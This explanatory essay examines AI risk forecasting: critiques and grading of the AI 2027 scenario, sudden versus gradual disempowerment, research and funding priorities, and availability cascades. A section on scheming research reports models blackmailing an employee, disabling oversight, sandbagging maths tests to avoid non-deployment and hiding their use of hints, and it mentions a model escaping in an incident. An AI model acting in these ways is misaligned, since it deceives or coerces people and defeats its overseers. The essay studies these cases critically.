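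Replying to the LessWrong post *My AI predictions for 2027*, one AI 2027 author called the scenario roughly an "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction". In other words, this author thought there was about a four in five chance that progress would be slower.

When the medians moved later, newspapers reported the change as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared an old estimate of the most likely year with new medians or with the output of a new model. It also complained that they had attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions. Moving from 2027 to the end of 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two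 and a half. The papers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, which made the mistake easy to make.

The most likely year changed much less. In early 2026 both men still put it around 2028 or 2029, and Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

Lifland thinks the title encouraged people to focus on the date more than the authors had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He still considers the overall effect good because many people came to believe that AGI could arrive soon. Sun, who doubts many of the story's predictions, admires its authors for giving dates that make it possible to prove them wrong. But the dates inside the story were enough for that. Putting one in the title mainly drew more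 attention to the year, without room to say how probable it was.

### Thriller writing and missing probabilities

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI 2027 relies on storytelling where it lacks evidence. The scenario moves through five AI systems, each far more capable than the last, but Marcus found no real explanation of how anyone would build the later ones. Instead of explaining how the third system works, it describes the president's briefing about it. Graphs and citations make the scenario look like science. It reminded Marcus of the Linda problem, in which people judge a more detailed description to be more likely, even though added detail cannot raise its probability.

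He also complained that AI 2027 gives no probabilities for its steps and no serious analysis of other futures. As an illustration, he supposed that the dark ending needed eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The probability of that ending would then be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of the exact story was "extremely small". He thinks people can still learn from it, because he expects the real future to resemble it in broad outline. Marcus's calculation is little help in judging whether it will, because the 5% figures were only illustrative, the steps are unlikely to be independent, and AI could take power by other routes or later.

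His complaint about missing probabilities is stronger. AI 2027 has supplements with numerical forecasts, including one on the AI's possible aims, but a reader absorbed in the story has little reason to stop and look up how likely the authors thought each event was. The narrative presents the AI's aims as plainly as the advances in coding, though the authors were much less sure of the aims.

Marcus's own forecasts have had mixed success. He expected AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, to remain demonstrations for years, but by September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was generating revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. He was more accurate in doubting that agents would be "great" at AI research by the end of 2025, when they were helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of the work.

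He also feared that the story would speed up the race it was meant to warn about, by advertising AI companies to investors and alarming hawks in Washington and Beijing. Kokotajlo shares the worry about companies and told Sun that it keeps him up at night a bit, but he expects they would find another justification without his. Both men were guessing at how companies would respond.

### The timeline model

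The authors also published a model of when AI would be able to do all the coding in AI research. It extrapolates the growth of time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the model's code and objected above all to one of its curves. If time horizons grow exponentially, each doubling takes the same time. Lifland gave that possibility a weight of 45%, and gave another 45% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the original version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less. The time needed for every future doubling is then

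4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A system that can only do tasks lasting a few billionths of a second reaches an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that can do 15-minute tasks. titotal found that another simple curve fitted the existing data about equally well but put the time horizon in 2030 at only a few months. The forecast therefore depended largely on the choice of curve.

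Lifland's defence is that the trend has to bend upwards at some point. If AI eventually becomes better than the best people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite. He also thinks that a system able to do a hundred-year task would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one. These arguments give reason to expect such a curve eventually, but not by 2027. He acknowledged to AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and that people disagree wildly about how long a time horizon full automation of coding would require.

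He accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model, though he rejected the view that such modelling has little value. Corrections to the model were one reason his median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. A later version of the model puts 90% of its weight on superexponential growth but allows for a wide range of speeds.

The criticism matters less to the story than one might expect, because Kokotajlo had settled on 2027 by judgement before the model existed. Lifland described the timeline forecast as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, although their work on later stages did affect the spacing of events. A reader who saw the story and the model together could easily have assumed that the model had produced the date.

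### Does the story leave enough time for delays?

Critics have also said that AI 2027 reflects the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because people picture it going to plan. Marcus pointed to earlier promises, such as the claim in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. He added that delays accumulate in a scenario like this one. If AI speeds up AI research later than predicted, everything that depends on that speedup happens later too.

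Lifland's estimates show how a scenario can reach AGI too early even when none of its steps is unusually quick. In early 2026, his median for the full automation of coding was 2032 and his median for AGI was 2035, but his median for the time between them was only 15 months. A scenario with automated coding in 2032 and AGI 15 months later would therefore place AGI nearly two years before his median date for it.

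This happens because a stage can overrun by decades but can't finish decades early. With several stages, at least one has a good chance of being very late. The median for the final outcome reflects that chance, but a story in which every stage takes a typical time leaves it out. Adding surprises to the story would help only if some were long delays.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo owed much of his credibility to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario published in 2021. Sun found that it matched the present in many ways. For example, she said that people can now create a website by describing it in a sentence, and that the public keeps hearing about confusing cases of deceptive AI. Working through each year also made Kokotajlo ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that companies might train them to be dull and users would then demand more personality.

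He says he got a lot wrong too, and AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. He also thinks dozens of people who followed the field closely could have done as well, but were too busy to write their ideas down.

A few examples picked out afterwards are weak evidence of accuracy, because predictions that came true are easier to notice. A proper assessment would score every claim in the scenario and compare the result with other forecasts from 2021. The scenario also grew out of a workshop at which several people wrote their own, and a scenario that resembles what happened is more likely to become famous than one that doesn't. Kokotajlo also stopped at 2026. He had meant to continue as far as AGI but, in his words, "chickened out", so the scenario's success is little evidence of how well he can predict what comes after 2026.

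### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026 the authors compared the story's predictions for 2025 with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some of the comparisons were:

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
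| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The authors first averaged within categories, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors were grading their own work, but they chose the less flattering method and published the details.

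The authors also had to choose which version of their prediction to grade. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model in which coding is automated in early 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the authors originally published. That graph contained an error, which titotal had helped to uncover. But it was the prediction readers saw, so 0.66 is a fairer score for the authors' public prediction.

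The least successful prediction, at 17% on the authors' scale, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole plot. They attribute the low score mainly to overestimating the speed-up in early 2025, and think the speed-up has since grown at roughly the rate they expected. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe the speed-up directly.

AI 2027's excess optimism about coding may have come from beliefs that many forecasters shared, not from the story format. Forecasters in a separate survey were not writing a story, but they also overestimated progress, predicting a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. They predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue, while AI 2027's figure was slightly too low.

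*Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post by an outside observer, similarly found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September. The post relied on a newer version of one of the tests named in the story and covered too little time to show much about the longer trend. The AI 2027 team later rechecked the predictions and estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the story.

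If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, its leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. The authors expected investment in computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that the leap will happen. The grades can't confirm that, because the predictions for 2025 came mostly from extending trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI rapidly improving itself.

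Success with the early predictions is still some evidence for the scenario's timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on tests than people who expected it later, so slow gains would have counted against the early dates. But two forecasters can agree about test scores and disagree about how well the scores measure progress towards human-level AI. AI Futures Project doubted that even the results for 2026 would make anyone highly confident about whether the leap would begin in 2027.

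### Who read it, and whose forecasts changed?

AI 2027 had an unusually large audience for a forecast. Its authors counted almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, and Lifland says the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. According to Marcus, Vice President Vance claimed to have read it, though reading it doesn't show that he changed any of his probability estimates.

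Lifland told AXRP that many people had moved in the right direction, towards thinking that AGI could come quickly. He gave no before-and-after figures, and authors are more likely to hear from readers they impressed. AI also improved a great deal during the same months, which could also explain the shift.

The two endings of AI 2027 would make a good experiment because they share the same story, including the case for rapid progress, up to the committee's vote. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one ending or the other, then ask how likely they think an AI takeover is. A large gap between the two groups' answers would suggest that a few pages of plot had changed their estimates, unless one ending contained better arguments than the other.

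Kokotajlo hoped other people would write rival scenarios, so that readers would see many possible futures and not mistake one for a certainty. A contest drew only about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor. Lifland was also disappointed that so few good alternatives followed, especially given how much attention the original received.

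## Do dramatic scenarios decide which AI risks get research and money?

Researchers have examined sudden AI takeover much more closely than other catastrophes they consider about as likely. But most published research on AI safety concerns undramatic failures, and some large foundations gave more to groups working on AI's present harms even after extinction became a news story in 2023. The available spending figures are too coarse to show how much spending is due to a scenario's drama and how much to sensible judgement about the risk.

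### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

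Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative catastrophe with a story set in 2040. Fake video has made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these, but each makes the others harder to handle. By the conjunction rule, this particular combination is less likely than accumulative catastrophe in general. Kasirzadeh calls the story a "perfect storm", which suggests that even someone who argues that undramatic risks matter may need some drama to hold a reader's attention.

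In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that doesn't require a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems can't run without them. Employers need workers, and pay for labour has made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what people want. Governments need tax revenue, so they have a reason to represent the people who pay it.

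Suppose AI systems do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Wages shrink, and people lose influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies earning those profits can spend part of them on changing laws and opinions in their favour. People could end up unable to influence events or, in the worst case, to afford basic necessities. All this could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, and the economy might grow throughout, so the usual statistics would show little sign of the problem.

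This scenario resembles the future Bostrom described, in which competition slowly erodes what people value, and it is also too gradual to make a good film. It has weaknesses as a forecast, too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers still needed people, disempowerment could stop there.

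Sudden and gradual catastrophes also call for different precautions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford to live. Much of the work of preventing this would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous behaviour can do little about either. A funder who pictures only a takeover may therefore never consider the people best placed to prevent a gradual loss of control.

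### How likely do researchers find each scenario?

According to Kulveit and colleagues, deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. That would be reasonable if researchers thought these were by far the likeliest routes to catastrophe. In August 2020, 75 researchers from organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and some independent ones, answered a survey that allows a rough check. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divided the probability among five scenarios and "other":

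- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, turn on people once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

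The median probability for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%. The scenario of a single hostile system had nevertheless received far more scrutiny than the others, largely through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Researchers disagreed strongly despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their median confidence in their own answers was two on a scale from zero to six. The survey therefore shows that researchers had no agreed reason to concentrate on one scenario, but it doesn't establish that the scenarios are equally likely.

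Some of the imbalance could be because research takes time to catch up with researchers' views. Most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous few years, and 69% of the researchers had lowered their probability for the single hostile system since entering the field. Research begun when they considered it more likely would have continued after they changed their minds. A funder who followed their answers would still have spent a lot on takeover, because the median total for the first three scenarios, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control, was 50%.

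The researchers gave "other scenarios" a median of 20%, more than any scenario on the list. By contrast, people who saw the incomplete diagram of car faults left too little probability for causes it didn't name. The researchers seem to have been more aware of what was missing, although nobody knows whether 20% was enough. Some described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

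### Why might takeover stories spread more easily?

An AI takeover scenario has a villain, unlike one in which humans slowly lose influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Justin Barrett, who studies the origins of religion, argues that people detect agents too readily because missing a real predator is much more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer adds that descriptions of nonhuman things as human-like are easy to remember and pass on.

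If they are right, a story about an AI that seeks power should spread further than an account of falling wages, regardless of how probable each is. This is an inference from research on religion and perception. Researchers could test it by asking people to retell both kinds of scenario to one another and measuring how much of each they preserve.

Scholars who study AI have noticed the same imbalance. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing and literature in the summer of 2020. The interviewees felt that public stories swung between AI as a threat and AI as a cure for everything, and they mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film. One said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark describe superintelligence so vividly that it becomes easy to discuss, which "doesn't necessarily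 mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies". Another thought people hear little about AI's small benefits in factories, farms and postal sorting because storytellers rarely spend time in those places.

Chubb and colleagues studied what these scholars believed about AI stories but did not count the stories. In 2020, before AI systems could write working software, almost all the scholars also thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for people as "absolute nonsense". Someone who thinks an outcome is impossible will consider any attention to it excessive, so the interviews are better evidence that takeover stories are familiar than that they get too much attention.

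### What do safety researchers study?

Dramatic scenarios do not seem to decide what scientists work on, judging by the published research on AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when a picture is slightly corrupted. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the papers that directly discuss existential risk.

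Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search method probably exaggerates this contrast. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and engineers routinely call a program robust if it copes with noisy data. They left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, though many researchers first publish work on AI safety in these places. The search also ended on 1 November 2023. They acknowledge the omissions and the end date.

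Their finding is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' claim because the two describe different bodies of work. Takeover and misuse may dominate research on existential risk while making up a small part of AI safety research as a whole. Paper counts also don't measure cost, since a project that occupied ten people for two years may produce as many papers as one student did in a month.

A survey of priorities comes closer to the question of money. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical research from one to five. An area's importance was how far solving its problems would reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. Its tractability was how likely an extra $10 million over two years was to produce significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas, and these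 came top:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
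| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

A single rating could change the order. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a three instead of a five, its average would have fallen to 4.33 and its product to about 18.4, below all the others in the table. O'Brien and colleagues say that readers should treat the results only as a rough guide. The experts also rated areas they knew well, and the survey found them mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area. People who have spent years on a problem are likely to consider it important.

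Weapons, deceptive machines and hacking are familiar from thrillers, but the growth of abilities in larger models is not. Some dangers are both dramatic and serious, so the ranking isn't clear evidence that drama influences experts. It also can't show that experts think gradual harms matter less, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and research on how AI interacts with society, the fields most obviously needed to address gradual disempowerment. Interactions among many AI systems did rank consistently well, and Kulveit and colleagues also want more people to study them.

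### Can anyone compare priorities with spending?

Comparing these ratings with spending would require budgets divided into the same 105 areas that O'Brien and colleagues listed. Foundations often publish their grants, but a grant may support a whole organisation that works on several problems. AI companies do much of the research and rarely publish what each project costs. Computing time is also hard to assign to one area, because a company may use the same experiment to improve a product and to make it safer.

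Even with better accounts, a mismatch between the experts' ratings and past spending would not by itself show that funders had divided the money badly. The experts judged what the next $10 million would achieve, not how much an area should receive in total. Suppose that funders have spent $50 million on tests for hacking and $2 million on tests for subtle manipulation. Even if that split was sensible, experts might now rate manipulation higher because researchers have already done the easy work on hacking.

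The experts surveyed considered eight areas highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. These areas include protecting AI systems from theft and working out what happens inside the systems. A foundation that made large, long-term grants in these areas would appear to ignore the survey's ranking even if it agreed with the experts.

O'Brien and colleagues worry about a different distortion, in which funders and new researchers follow the most visible laboratories and the currently popular approaches. They can do this without having read any scenarios, so an area may receive too much money because a famous laboratory works on it rather than because a scenario frightened people.

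### Does research on scheming rely on anecdotes?

Dramatic stories about AI can come from research as well as from films. Some researchers study scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that this research has relied too much on striking anecdotes, often without proper comparisons. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

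They compare it to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee named Nim, but his recordings of every interaction showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Anecdotes had helped the field attract money, but funders withdrew from all of it after Terrace published his results.

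Some well-known AI experiments also produced memorable stories. In one fictional scenario, a model learned of an employee's affair from an email and used it for blackmail. In another experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled the mechanism for overseeing it. A reader who remembers these cases may not know how often the behaviour occurred or whether a more ordinary instruction would have produced it.

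Summerfield and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). One well-documented case can be enough to establish a capability. To establish a propensity, researchers need to know how often the system behaves that way, both in the conditions tested and in others. Many people infer a propensity after hearing about a single case.

Some of the research they review does include comparisons. In one experiment, a model did worse on mathematics questions when researchers told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half right. In another, researchers gave models hints, and the models acknowledged relying on them in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. These results are more than anecdotes, though they still need explaining.

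Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing AI systems as if they had minds, for example when researchers write that models "understand that they are scheming". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the related point that experts who use such language can assume the understanding that is in dispute. More neutral wording would help readers judge the evidence. But a system that disables its own oversight is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing, so the case for funding research depends more on how often systems behave this way than on how researchers describe it.

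Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in theory, partly because models learn from text full of human schemes, and they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. Their paper came out before the OpenAI model escaped in the Hugging Face incident. A real intrusion is harder to dismiss as a product of an artificial prompt, although we can't tell from one incident how common such behaviour is.

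### Availability cascades

Repetition can make a danger seem more probable even when nobody has learned anything new. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a self-reinforcing process they called an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible when they hear it often, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often. Some people repeat it because they take other people's confidence as evidence, while others doubt it but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Activists, journalists and companies can start or speed up a cascade by publicising a striking case.

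Kuran and Sunstein's examples included Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State on top of a chemical dump. They considered the evidence of harm to residents weak, but public alarm in the late 1970s forced an evacuation and contributed to a large federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites.

The error comes from counting the same evidence several times. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance, then hears ten experts say they are worried, but can't tell whether they reached that view independently. If each independent opinion multiplies her odds by 1.5, her probability should rise to about 37% if all ten are independent, but only to about 1.5% if nine are repeating the tenth.

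Events in the spring of 2023 resembled a cascade. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later, an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems, and the following week Yudkowsky called for a shutdown in *Time* magazine. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the technology, and many leading researchers and company heads signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Each event brought more news coverage. But GPT-4 was also new evidence about what AI could do, and many of the signatories knew the subject well enough to judge for themselves. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by telling people which experts had relied on one another and seeing whether people's risk estimates fell.

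A dismissal can spread in the same way. During that summer and autumn, many critics said that talk of extinction distracted from AI's present harms, usually without offering evidence that it did. A reader who saw this criticism in several publications might have assumed that someone had tested it. An editorial in *Nature* endorsed the criticism and called the warnings "fearmongering narratives". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to reject leading AI scientists' concerns so confidently.

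### Presidents and thrillers

Two American presidents reportedly took a danger more seriously because of fiction. Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a biological attack on New York, and was alarmed enough to ask officials whether it was realistic. In 1998 he asked Congress for more money to prepare for such attacks.

The government was already moving toward this spending before Clinton read the novel. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to help American cities prepare for chemical and biological attacks. The novel may have made Clinton act faster or ask for more. Showing that it caused the policy would require evidence that he would otherwise have done less, such as a smaller request that officials revised after he read it.

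When Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found more to worry about. His administration had published principles for AI a year before the order, and had invited the heads of leading AI companies to the White House two months before the film came out. The order also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which the film is not about. The aide's remark is decent evidence that the film made an impression on Biden, but little evidence of whether the film changed the order.

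Both anecdotes are memorable, so they can also mislead people about how policy is made. Journalists rarely report on a president who watched a thriller and then did nothing, but researchers would have to include such cases to measure fiction's influence on policy.

### Do institutions neglect present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about extinction distract individual readers from present harms. The burst of attention to existential risk in 2023 offers a rough test of whether the subject distracts institutions, which their study did not examine. If that attention displaced concern about present harms, groups that work on those harms should have struggled to raise money.

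Several did better than before. The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, the Distributed AI Research Institute studies AI's effects on marginalised groups, and AI for the People works on racial justice. Dividing each grant by its length gives these annual amounts:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
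| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

The increases rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but they don't show that talk of existential risk had no effect. ChatGPT had made every aspect of AI more prominent, and these groups might have received still more if nobody had talked about extinction. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so some decisions may reflect earlier priorities. A better test would follow many funders for several years and compare those whose leaders became concerned about existential risk with those whose leaders didn't.

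The evidence from policy is mixed. Biden's order addressed a wide range of present harms, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights, fake images and election interference. But at the international AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, three of the four discussions of risks were about subjects related to existential risk. The British organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do their part, but governments still used a rare gathering mainly for the more dramatic dangers.

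Attention to one danger can also bring attention to another. A person who looks up AI because of a warning about extinction may come across an article about biased software. Google search data are consistent with attention both spreading to other dangers and being drawn away from them. In a simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 onwards, greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright, slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and no clear change for most other topics. Some other event could have caused these changes.

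### When does an unlikely risk deserve money?

Even if a dramatic story first drew attention to a danger, spending money on it may be the right decision. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, which carried seven people when it exploded in 1986. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

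This makes the decision to study a risk fairly insensitive to scenario effects. Even if stories had made AI researchers' median estimate of the risk, 5%, a hundred times too high, the true figure would be one in 2,000, which is still 5,000 times Price's limit. The comparison is loose, because Price's limit is for a single flight and the AI estimate has no deadline, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

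One objection is that anyone could then demand unlimited money by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the problem doesn't apply here because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those estimates can depend heavily on how a question is worded, though even the superforecasters' median was far from tiny.

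Price's argument shows why people should take a risk seriously, but it doesn't determine how much they should spend on it. It gives no reason to prioritize sudden takeover over gradual disempowerment, since both could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. To choose between them, a funder also has to consider how much difference her money would make and how much others already spend on each.

Suppose she gives gradual disempowerment a 6% chance and sudden takeover a 2% chance, and considers them equally bad. She estimates that $10 million would reduce the chance of takeover by a hundredth, from 2% to 1.98%, but would reduce the chance of gradual disempowerment by only a thousandth, from 6% to 5.994%. She should then spend the money on preventing takeover, even though she thinks it is much less likely, because that removes more than three times as much risk. The answer could reverse if other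 funders have already paid for the most useful work on takeover.

Her estimate of what the money can achieve may depend on what she can picture. A test that catches a scheming AI system is much easier to imagine than a project that keeps people economically necessary. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The lack of a plan is a reason to expect less from a large programme, but it may also mean that too few people have looked for one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers try to estimate how much influence people have already lost, which researchers could begin without knowing how to restore it.

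## Can a lack of vivid examples make people underestimate AI?

People can underestimate an event because they have no examples of it to remember, and AI forecasters have underestimated progress on several tests. But nobody has shown that a lack of examples caused those errors. Ordinary forecasting habits, such as staying too close to the last known figure, would also produce them. Forecasters have also expected some changes too early.

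### Events with no precedent

People who judge probability by recalling examples have nothing to recall when an event has never happened, and they may take the lack of examples as a sign that the event is unlikely. With AI, they can't easily think of a time when it transformed an economy, but they may remember disappointments, such as the unmet early promises about driverless cars.

The lack of a precedent is evidence against transformative AI arriving soon, but it can be weak evidence. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without producing transformative AI. Suppose it had a 4.2% chance of arriving in each of those years. The chance of 70 years without it would be about 5% (0.958⁷⁰), which is low but not negligible. At the same yearly rate, it would have roughly a two-in-three chance of arriving in the next 25 years. A constant rate is unrealistic because the computers of 1960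 were far too weak to transform anything, but that makes the early years even less informative about the next 25.

### Learning the odds from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether people treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. They asked 100 students at an Israeli university to choose between gambles, with each point worth two cents. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew an outcome from one of the gambles. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

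| Choice | Chose the 32-point gamble after reading the odds | Chose it after drawing samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Take a 25% chance of winning 3, or a 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Students who had drawn samples acted as though the rare outcome mattered less, whether it was a large loss or a large prize. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

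Many students had not seen the rare outcome. They typically clicked about seven times on each button, and an event with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. In the second problem in the table, 18 of the 25 students who drew samples never saw the 32-point prize. Small samples are also more likely to underrepresent a rare event than to overrepresent it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, about 392 will see the event less than 10% of the time and about 323 will see it more than 10% of the time.

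Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explains the gap. If so, the students judged sensibly from what they saw but had seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. Hertwig and colleagues had already found that people give more weight to what they saw last, which could also contribute to the gap. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest draws, so a person who relies on them will tend to neglect it even after many draws.

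The students made choices but didn't state probabilities, so some may have known roughly how likely the rare outcome was and still given it little weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people act on a risk than about what probability they would give if asked.

### Why climate change worried people so little

Elke Weber, who proposed the finite pool of worry, also worked on that experiment and used it to explain public attitudes to global warming. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do. In 2006, few people in most regions had been noticeably harmed by global warming. Climate scientists who worked in the Arctic had seen its effects, and they also relied more on statistics and models than the public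 did.

Weber's theory predicts that people will worry too little about a rare danger until it happens, and too much just after it does.

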